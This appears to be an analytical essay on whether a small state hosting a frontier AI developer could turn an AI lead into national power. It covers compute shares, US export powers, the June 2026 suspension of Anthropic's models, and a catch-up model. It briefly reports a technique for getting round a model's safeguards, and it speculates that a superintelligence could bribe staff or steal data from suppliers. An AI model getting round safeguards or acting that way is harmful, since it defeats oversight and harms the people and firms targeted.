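# Small States Hosting a Frontier AI Developer and the Prospects for National Mobilisation

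## The question and the case that made it concrete

Some researchers argue that a small, technologically advanced country could turn a temporary lead in artificial intelligence (AI) into industrial or military power far beyond its size. The country would need to host one of the few companies that train the most capable AI systems, direct that company's work toward a national effort, and make enough progress before larger countries caught up or intervened. No country has tried this, and none of the leading AI companies is based in a small country today.

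For most of the industrial age, a small population limited a country's industrial and military power. Factories needed workers and armies needed soldiers, and a country of ten million had few of either. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI could break this link. Once machines do the work of both engineers and factory workers, a thinly populated state with automated industry could field far more firepower than a populous state without it. If the populous state automates too, size matters again, so the small state's opportunity lasts only until then.

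### Terms

A *small state* is a country with roughly 1% of world output or less, such as Israel. The *great powers* that matter most are the United States and China, since either can coerce most other countries by economic or military means. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. One example is OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT.

Such a company depends on *compute*, the stock of AI chips, with their power and networking, that it uses to train and run its models. Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded what the company's chips could handle, and it stopped taking new subscribers within three days. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), puts the world's stock at 17.1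 million H100-equivalents, of which one per cent is 171,000. This unit rates every chip against the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Suppose a developer's models find a way to run themselves on half the chips. The developer can then run twice as many AI researchers on the hardware it already owns, and they find the next improvement sooner. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish this software loop from two slower ones, in which AI designs better chips and expands chip production. A small state would have to rely mainly on software, where progress needs no new factories. The expected result is *superintelligence*, AI far better than the best people at nearly every kind of mental work.

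An *industrial explosion* is the physical counterpart, in which output grows rapidly because machines build more machines without human labour. The simplest example is a robot factory that builds the robots for a second factory. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year.

The last term, *decisive strategic advantage*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". For example, a state would have one if it could destroy every rival's nuclear forces before any missile was launched. Economic size alone is not enough. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has pointed out that the American economy is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's,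 but the United States still cannot dominate North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons.

Experts disagree about whether AI could give anyone such an advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor with superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI will take over much human work but won't let one state prevail over the rest. A third group expects people to lose control of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also lists among the risks of an arms race. The case for small states belongs to the dominance doctrine, so it assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence can control it.

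### Where the leading developers are

At the end of 2026 the leading developers are American, and the strongest challengers are Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the United States. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The count is a rough guide because the research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand. The chart covers only selected places, but the total for Europe was two, the British and French models, so Switzerland and Sweden had none.

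Small states have AI talent but lack the computing hardware. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, while the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

The best AI models have only a short lead over the rest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best private models with those that anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the private frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

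### The exchange of August 2025

On 20 August 2025 Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought published *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay on whether the country that led in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output through growth alone, without attacking anyone. He considered two large countries, the United States and China. In his basic argument, bigger economies grow faster, so the biggest pulls away. Once he allowed for trade among the other countries, he concluded that the leader would need to start with more than half of world output. It would also have to stop other countries from copying its technology, and he was unsure that it could. He deliberately left military intervention out of the analysis.

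On that reasoning a small state has no chance, since it starts with 1% and needs more than 50%. An appendix on single companies describes a possible way around this. A company also starts tiny, but if it alone had advanced AI for a time, and its machines copied themselves fast enough, it might overtake everyone before a rival caught up. Davidson thought this unlikely, though "strikingly plausible".

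Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, went further in the comments under the essay. He claimed that even a small nation could easily outgrow the rest of the world if it had a sizeable head start in the intelligence explosion and other countries neither attacked it physically nor imposed a very strong embargo or blockade. He thought a head start of years would definitely be enough, and months might be. He suspected that an embargo might fail anyway, depending on how much manufacturing and raw material it takes to start an advanced robot economy. He was not recommending that any nation try to outgrow the world this way, and he is also a co-author of a roadmap for delaying superintelligence. He and Davidson argued at length over copying, which Kokotajlo expected to be far too slow to matter and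 Davidson did not.

Israel became the worked example. Kokotajlo first imagined Israel six months ahead in the intelligence explosion with 5% of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much. The 5% figure was generous, since it is several times Israel's share of world output and would be about 855,000 H100-equivalents on Stanford HAI's total. He dropped this scenario in the same comment because he thought the United States would use its extra chips to catch up quickly. He replaced it with one in which Israel has superintelligence and the United States needs six more months to get it. He called that setup unlikely but asked readers to suppose it anyway.

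In the abandoned version, Israel is six months ahead of the United States, which is moving faster. In the replacement, the United States needs six months to catch up with all its chips at work, so the figure already accounts for the American advantage. This fixes the logic, but Kokotajlo did not explain how a country with a fraction of American compute got there first. Six months is also about twice the lead that Raschka measured between the private frontier and the best downloadable Chinese model.

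Kokotajlo described what Israel might do with the time. Its converted factories would turn out cheap, effective robots. It would have almost unlimited income from software, drugs, films, video games and consulting, and would spend the money on rare minerals and other materials. Within months it would be close to covering its desert with fusion reactors and strip mines, or with whatever the new economy ran on. While American companies were still converting factories to build their first robots, Israel would be producing advanced robots and weapons in quantity, a gap he likened to some fifty years of ordinary military progress. The military comparison drew on an older essay of his, and he had conceded in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of that essay's key arguments was "importantly flawed". He also accepted that the rest of the world would eventually catch up unless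 Israel turned its lead into control of territory or of resources in space.

Davidson asked whether the case assumed that the laboratory and the government would merge, then mobilise Israel's people and machines nationwide to start an industrial explosion within its borders. Without a merger, he reasoned, the company would trade with some Israeli firms and many more foreign ones, so Israel itself would pull ahead only if the company could outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Kokotajlo replied that he had imagined close cooperation but did not think it necessary. The company could sell popular products, spend the proceeds on materials and labour, and build its own robot economy. That would explain the growth, but if the company can manage without Israel, it is hard to see why the resulting power would be Israel's.

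They also disagreed about suppliers. Davidson's example was ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. He thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence would get around ASML by buying the company, bribing its staff or stealing its data. Davidson accepted some of this but still expected many months of delay. By the end, he found it more plausible that a single laboratory could outgrow the world, though he would still bet against it based on the economic fundamentals.

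### The growth that most economists do not expect

Both men assumed a kind of growth that most economists do not foresee. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, highly accurate forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median forecast in each group was growth of 2.5% a year. When asked to suppose rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, economists still expected growth of about 3.5% a year by 2050, a rate that doubles an economy in twenty years.

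Economists gave that rapid scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their written reasons included slow and uneven adoption, and the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. They were far from certain about growth under rapid progress, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2050.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect an explosion in AI capabilities but doubt that economic growth will be nearly as fast. They write that standard theory allows such rapid growth because automation removes labour as a bottleneck. In practice, it would require fast automation across the whole economy, buyers for all the new output and several other conditions at the same time. They call growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next ten to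 fifteen years.

None of this directly refutes Kokotajlo. The economists were forecasting US gross domestic product, whereas Binder counts physical output in an economy that reinvests nearly everything it makes in more machines. Kokotajlo assumes that a superintelligence directs the construction, which nobody asked the economists to consider. Construction time is a stronger objection, because a robot factory takes time to build in the Negev just as it does in Ohio, and a country with a six-month lead has very little time to spare.

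### The steps from a developer to a powerful state

The Israel scenario contains eight steps, some of which Kokotajlo stipulated and some of which came out only under Davidson's questions:

1. Get the developer. Kokotajlo's Israel already has one.
2. Hold the lead against rivals that have more compute and every reason to copy.
3. Join the developer to the state by ownership, law or contract, so that the two act as one. This is the merger Davidson asked about.
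4. Mobilise, which means shifting labour, capital and materials from ordinary uses to the national goal.
5. Grow industry until machines are building machines at great speed.
6. Secure foreign inputs, from minerals to ASML's equipment.
7. Convert the output into military power.
8. Survive the reactions of other countries. Kokotajlo made this a condition of the whole argument.

These steps need not happen in order. Other governments could react as soon as they learn that a leading developer is moving or changing hands. The leader in AI also need not be the leader in industry. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one. A small state that completed only half the steps might become very rich without becoming dangerous to anyone.

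The full result requires every step to succeed, which is hard even when each one looks manageable. If each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole chain would have about a 6% chance. At 90% each, it would have about a 43% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, and the real odds depend on one another. An AI that could build the factories would also help to find substitutes for missing imports and to design the weapons, but it would give other countries a much stronger reason to intervene early.

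## How a small state could come to host a frontier developer

Unlike Kokotajlo's Israel, a real small state would first have to get a developer. It could grow a company at home, build on the local research branch of a foreign company, persuade an existing developer to move, or attract people who leave a developer to found a new one. In each case, it matters who can give the company binding orders, because a state cannot direct a developer that another government can shut down.

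A small state needs more than a developer's local office to host a frontier developer. In October 2026 Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with the government on AI safety and model evaluation. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports plans for technical exchanges on testing and incident response, but gives no headcount or funding figure. OpenAI had committed more in May, with S$300 million (about US$235 million) and roughly 200 roles for an applied AI lab. Neither arrangement gives Singapore a trained model's *weights*, the learned numbers that anyone with enough chips could use to run it. If Singapore closed both offices, the two companies would continue training models in the United States.

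### Home-grown companies and foreign branches

Abu Dhabi has tried to build its own developer. Its government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre based in the emirate, whose Falcon models led a widely used ranking of downloadable models for a time in 2023. The emirate's rulers could halt the work at any time. No foreign government could order the institute to stop, although the United States could refuse it chips. Later Falcon models have not kept up with the leading American and Chinese models.

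France, a middle power, has come closer to hosting a frontier developer with Mistral, though the company is still not among the world's leading developers. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023. They own it together with private investors, and ASML has been the largest of these investors since September 2025. Mistral is subject to French and EU law, so the French government could stop it, but the US government could not do so directly.

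Money explains much of the gap. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) puts Meta's capital spending for the year at $125 billion, more than Germany's defence budget, and notes that Meta's models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent chips from its rival xAI for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. That rental would take 2.5% of Israel's annual GDP of roughly $600 billion, and Meta's programme would take more than a fifth. Norway's sovereign fund, worth about $2 trillion, could cover either. Meta's experience suggests that a state spending this much would get a large developer, though not necessarily a leading one.

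A state that hosts a research branch of a foreign company gains the talent without having to pay for it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where Demis Hassabis and two partners founded the original company in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and it now builds Google's Gemini models with staff in London, California and elsewhere. Britain could order DeepMind to stop work and shut down its machines in London, but it could not make Google's parent company, Alphabet, hand over weights stored in America. British ministers have been able to block takeovers of AI companies on security grounds since 2022, but they cannot apply that power to the 2014 purchase.

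The US government has more control over the same branch because it can give orders to Alphabet. In June 2026 it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of Anthropic's models. A similar order covering Gemini would lock British researchers in London out of a model they had helped to build. A small state that seized such a branch would gain an office building and very able staff, but the staff could resign.

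### Why an American developer probably could not leave

No frontier developer has yet moved its base from one country to another. The closest case is Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December, and in January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese export controls. The ministry claimed this authority even though Manus had already left China and had no frontier weights or giant data centres to move, since it ran on other companies' models.

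An American developer would find it much harder to move abroad, according to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a February 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. A company that left but kept renting American data centres would still be subject to US government control. To escape that control, it would have to take its chips, money, model weights and staff with it, and the president has some power over nearly all of them.

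Chips fall under the US Export Administration Regulations, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The president can change what the rules cover without asking Congress. A company that ships its own chips to its own building in another country is exporting them, even though it sells nothing.

Redwood Research's essay suggests that the US government could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop the company from moving its funds or weights. The act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The essay predicts that officials would read that phrase broadly enough to cover frontier AI slipping out of American control. The government has already used the act to restrict American investment in chips abroad, so it could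 probably also cut the company off from American investors. Violating either law can lead to prison.

Individual staff could probably still leave with their own savings, but a whole company could not leave quietly. Hundreds or thousands of people would have to coordinate, and the company would need to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. Cloud providers, banks and shipping firms that helped would be breaking the law too.

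The company could also abandon everything and start again abroad. Redwood Research thinks it would then lose its place at the frontier unless it were already extremely far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, and Washington could press chip manufacturers not to sell the company new chips by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software. Any international bank that wanted to do business in America would have to turn the company away, which would make it hard even to pay salaries. If the company secretly took its weights, investigators would notice a highly capable model appearing without any visible training run.

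The essay argues on political grounds that a president would use these powers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI dominance a "national security imperative", the Biden administration had taken a similar line, and Congress has backed limits on chip sales with votes from both parties. A president might block even a move to an allied country. The United States has used sanctions to make European companies follow its policy on Iran, and the developer's departure would weaken American leverage over that ally. Blocking a departure is also much easier than nationalising the company, which would need Congress's approval.

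The claim about IEEPA is less secure than the one about chips. In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, notes that the act requires a declared emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and that it has long exempted informational materials. He was asking whether the government could have banned Americans from using an American model, where the foreign element is hard to find. A developer's move abroad would supply that element, but its lawyers might still try to argue that model weights are exempt as informational materials.

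In the comments, one reader also asked how the argument fitted with Nvidia's chip sales to China and the data centres being built in the Middle East, which suggested that commercial pressure could beat controls. The essay's author considered this weak evidence, because American companies profit from chip exports and Washington can stop them later, but it could hardly force a departed company to come back. Another reader doubted that export rules covered model weights at all at that time. A third thought that after two years or more, the location of today's chips would matter little compared with where companies make and install new ones.

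The reader who gave the most practical reply thought the essay could have based its argument on capital alone. The reader noted that American venture investment came to $340 billion in 2025, about 60% of the world's total, compared with $58 billion in Europe. Meta's capital spending for 2026 is more than twice the European figure. Raising enough capital is much easier for a state with a large sovereign fund, such as Norway or the United Arab Emirates, than for Israel or Austria.

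The lack of a suitable destination is harder to solve with money. One commenter could think of no country that was both rich enough to support a frontier developer and independent enough to put it beyond the reach of the United States, China or the EU. Others suggested Canada, and the essayist added that a company which produced near-human AI there might make Canada more independent. The sceptic replied that this got the order of events wrong, because a company cannot protect its move with a world-altering system it has not yet built, and once it has built one, its current host country has the system too and can send marines to take the servers. Any small state faces the same problem. If the company moves early, the state gets an ordinary company that has no special power to protect it, and if the company moves late, the American government must agree to let go of something it has strong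 reasons to keep.

### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government made the first known use of its export powers on AI models when it directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, Americans included, and left its other models running.

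Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and had become generally available only days earlier. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed, and Anthropic had limited it to selected users such as cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

The two sides disagreed about the cause. According to press reports collected by Christakis, Amazon and perhaps others had told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards, and senior officials thought it dangerous enough to want the model taken down. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Some of the officials involved reportedly came to regard the document that had raised the alarm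 as misleading. But a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, which made the government's motives harder to judge.

The nationality rule probably came from the government's use of American export law. Under that law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, but an American's use of it at home does not. Christakis found no other law that would have let the government pull the models so quickly. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily for everyone, so he doubts that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. He still criticises the rule because it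 shut out a French or British expert defending a hospital network but not an American criminal.

Allied governments had no warning. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported a European Commission spokesman as saying that the controls should not discriminate against partners. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replied in a post that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". French politicians from the far right to the far left called for technological independence. Shamir thought the immediate damage was small because GPT-5.5 remained available and most work does not need the best model. He also expected the controls to end soon because they barred foreign researchers whom Anthropic needed to build its next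 models.

The export controls on Anthropic's models ended in under three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* records. On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security problems and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity, and to help with standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. During the same weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. The government had requested this limit but had not ordered it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

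### Austria's proposal

Two days before the controls ended, the Austrian government released a letter to Virkkunen in which Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation, asked the EU to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" and offered legal certainty, market access and capital. The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports that he did not say how this could happen and admitted that people would doubt it was possible. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

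Austria, a small state that produces about half a per cent of world output, tried to bring in a frontier developer. But Pröll asked on behalf of the whole EU, whose market of 450 million people was the main attraction. He did not offer Vienna as a national home for the company, and nothing in his letter suggests that Austria wanted to direct its work.

The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls Austria's proposal unrealistic because Anthropic is a patriotic American company and the Trump administration would probably retaliate. Europe has some bargaining power, because American developers count on European revenue to help pay for their training runs and data centres. But Anthropic has shown no sign of wanting to move. At a European Parliament hearing on 14 July, its representative Donny Greenberg said the company would keep working with the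 US government on a sustainable framework (White, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*).

As a more modest way to gain influence, Shamir proposed building the data centres that American developers need, so that Washington would hesitate to cut Europe off. A reader of his article objected that the June order had reached foreigners working inside American laboratories, so the controls depended on the company's legal duties, not the location of its servers. Europe could therefore host all the servers without controlling access. The objection is strong as long as the developer is an American company that obeys American orders. A host government could seize servers on its soil, but it would then have to run them without the company's help and probably without new chips.

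The June episode confirmed part of the Redwood Research argument. The government treated access to a model as an export and acted without Congress, and Anthropic complied the same day. The rest of the argument was not tested, because Anthropic was not trying to leave and nobody had to freeze its funds or stop a shipment of chips. The company obeyed an order it disagreed with, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. The episode also did not show how long Washington could maintain such controls on a company it wanted to keep, since barring foreign staff slows the company's own research. That slowdown would matter much less if the company were already leaving.

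### New companies founded by departing staff

People can cross borders more easily than chips or weights, so starting a new company is the most open of the four routes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence with two partners. It is an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and its founders and private investors own it. It had only about twenty employees in early 2025, and investors valued it at $32 billion that April although it had no product.

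Israel could order the Tel Aviv office to stop work, but the United States could order the whole company to stop sharing controlled technology with foreigners, which would cut off Israeli staff who lacked American citizenship or permanent residence. It could also pressure Google, which supplies the company with chips. To make such a company Israel's own, the founders would have to register it in Israel, raise money that Washington could not block, and train its models on chips inside the country.

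Mistral's founders did the first of these in France, and the United States did not object. Companies abroad still hire freely from American laboratories. In the comments under the Redwood Research essay, its author accepted that staff can move, but thought that a visible mass departure would provoke a political response that a few departures at a time do not. A lasting order like the one of June 2026 might start such a mass departure, because it would stop foreign researchers in America from using the models they were hired to improve.

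The departing staff would bring knowledge and perhaps some money, but they could not lawfully bring their old employer's weights or code, so they would lose its lead. They could start from a downloadable Chinese model, but its three-month lag understates the real distance because the leading laboratories have stronger systems that they have not released. A small state that took this route would start behind those laboratories with far less compute, and would have to overtake them before it had a lead it could use.

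## How long a small state could hold an AI lead

If a small state overcame these obstacles and hosted the world's leading developer, rivals could match some parts of its lead much faster than others.

### What a lead consists of

A frontier developer needs compute, talent and data, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that mid-sized countries build advanced AI together. A developer also needs good algorithms for training and running its models.

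Better algorithms are the part of an AI lead that suits a small state best. A training method needs no factory and may fit on a few pages, so a country of any size can own one. Algorithms are also the easiest part of the lead to lose, because a rival who learns a better method can start using it the same week.

Data gives nobody much of an advantage. Most of what developers train on is public. The main exception is material they pay experts to write and label, and a small state could afford to buy plenty of it.

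Staff are harder to get. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who have since moved to the United States, so a small state would have to persuade many of them to return. Abecassis and colleagues also think a shortage of leading researchers partly explains why Meta trails despite its spending.

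A small state is least able to hold a lead in compute. The same proposal projects that the leading computing cluster's hardware will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. It concludes that no mid-sized country could stay at the frontier alone without something like a wartime economy. The projections already look low, since Anthropic pays xAI $15 billion a year to rent compute.

### Who has the compute

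The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share is still rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

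In late 2025 Abecassis and colleagues put the entire European Union's share at 5%, which makes Kokotajlo's 5% for Israel look even more generous.

A state also has to keep buying chips to keep its share. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a leader with 5% of that capacity could buy no more chips, its share would fall to about 2.8% after six months and 1.5% after a year. The decline might now be a little slower. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

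Export controls do not always stop a country from acquiring AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute and nearly 4% of the world's. A small state would find it harder to hide purchases on that scale because its electronics trade is much smaller.

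### Chips on a state's soil

A country's share of compute usually refers to the chips inside its borders, but a foreign company may own those chips and a customer on another continent may be using them. Rankings of AI supercomputers by country have the same weakness. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many of the systems it lists are available remotely through cloud services.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, show how far ownership and location can diverge. They divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine of them, but production on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam are linked to one, while production on Vietnamese territory accounts for four. They write that neither connection is enough to give a government control.

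Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A small state could therefore host a developer whose chips were in Texas, where they would be subject to US government orders.

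In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 would build it and run it with American partners. The terms, set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), reserve the compute for American *hyperscalers*, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, and for approved cloud providers.

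The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 1 gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them. That is 4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and newer chips would do more with the same power. Judged only by where data centres are located, the UAE would then be almost like the Israel that Kokotajlo describes.

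The UAE would control much less of the AI infrastructure on its territory than the location suggests. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the builder, so the state has a firm hold on the company. But the customers and chips are largely American. In return for access to the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

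The UAE's position improved in July 2026, when the US Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, obtain advanced AI chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The change also covers oil and gas technology (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). The Emirati state can now build up its own stock of chips. Washington could reverse the rule, but chips already in the UAE would keep running, and a lead of only six months would depend on those chips.

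Small states can also offer the speed that developers badly want. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) used a model to rank countries' competitiveness for data centres, with the United States and the UAE at the top, and found that the time needed to get power matters more than the price of that power. A one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life.

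The war with Iran showed that the Emirati plan is vulnerable to attack. Attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Iran's armed forces later named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters reported that officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country and may put some buildings underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

To have an AI lead of its own, the UAE would need a leading developer's staff and model weights as well as its own chips. It can now buy the chips, but it has no such developer. Most other countries with national AI programmes are even further from a lead. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that most of these programmes depend heavily on foreign technology, chiefly American.

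### How an intelligence explosion could widen a lead

A developer with a six-month lead but a tenth of its rival's compute would normally expect to lose that lead. The argument that a small state could keep its lead depends on an intelligence explosion, in which the leader's better AI workers make faster progress than the follower's, so the next generation of workers is better by a wider margin.

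Some of the chips in this process run the AI workers, which read results, think of new methods and write code. The rest run experiments, such as training a small model with a new method and comparing it with one trained the old way. Better algorithms let the same chips support more and cleverer workers. The gain for experiments is smaller, because even a brilliant researcher has to test ideas, and some can only be judged in large training runs.

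The compute bottleneck is the degree to which a shortage of chips for experiments slows AI research. If it is strong, a thousand excellent AI workers would mostly wait for results, but if it is weak, they could choose their experiments so well, and learn so much from small ones, that the shortage would hardly slow them.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let a developer's research speed be

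speed = (AI labour)^(1−β) × (experiment compute)^β

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly experiments limit progress. The leader has 5% of the world's compute and the follower has 50%. Both divide their chips between workers and experiments in the same proportion. The leader's AI workers produce *q* times as much research per chip as the follower's. The follower then moves at 10 / *q*^(1−β) times the leader's speed.

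Suppose the leader is ahead by six months of progress at its present pace. A follower that moves *s* times as fast as the leader, where *s* is above 1, catches up in 6 / (*s* − 1) months. The table lists catch-up times by the follower's relative speed.

| Leader's research per chip, compared with the follower's | Strong bottleneck (β = 0.8) | Weak bottleneck (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 times as fast; 20 days | 10 times as fast; 20 days |
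| 10 times | 6.3 times as fast; 34 days | 1.6 times as fast; 10 months |
| 100 times | 4 times as fast; 2 months | a quarter as fast; never |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.6 times as fast; never | almost no progress by comparison; never |

In the third row, the outcome depends on how strong the bottleneck is. If it is strong, the leader's hundredfold advantage amounts to only a factor of 2.5, and the follower's chips more than offset it. If it is weak, the follower falls further behind and trails by ten and a half months after six months.

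The last row uses Davidson's estimate that, in a very rapid intelligence explosion, six months of progress might bring a millionfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. A leader that far ahead would win under either assumption. But it could hardly have gained so much in six months unless the bottleneck was already weak, so the strong-bottleneck case in that row is probably impossible.

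The model holds *q* constant, but the follower's workers would improve as it caught up, so the last part of the gap would close faster than the model predicts. The model also assumes that ten times the inputs give ten times the progress. If they gave only about three times the progress, because many workers would be trying the same ideas, the two months in the third row would become six.

The follower's 50% of compute might also be divided among separate developers and other users. Epoch AI points out that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, since much of it serves other customers. If four American rivals shared the 50% equally and kept their results from each other, each would have 2.5 times the leader's compute. With a strong bottleneck and a hundredfold advantage for the leader, each would progress at almost exactly the leader's speed, and the gap would stay at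 six months. A small state's best hope may be that its rivals keep competing with each other, but an American government that saw a foreign developer pull ahead would have a good reason to make the American developers pool their chips.

How long the lead lasts also depends on the state's starting share of compute. A state with 1% of world compute would face a follower with fifty times as much. Even with a weak bottleneck and workers a hundred times as productive, it would lose its lead in about two years. With a strong bottleneck, it would lose its lead in ten days.

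### The dispute over copying

All of this assumes that the follower must rediscover what the leader knows. Copying would be quicker, but Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much quicker.

Kokotajlo noted that a company copying a rival's new product today has to buy it, take it apart, work out how it was made and change its own factories to match, which takes people months or years. If the leader's AIs were making progress at a hundred times the normal speed, he argued, the engineers copying its products would still work at human speed. If a copy took them a year, the leader would by then have made as much progress as would normally take a century.

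He also expected spying to fail. A spy has to recruit or impersonate somebody, and once AIs do the research, there may be no human who knows the important secrets. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he suspected that they account for only a small part of the spread of technology and that publishing and selling matter more.

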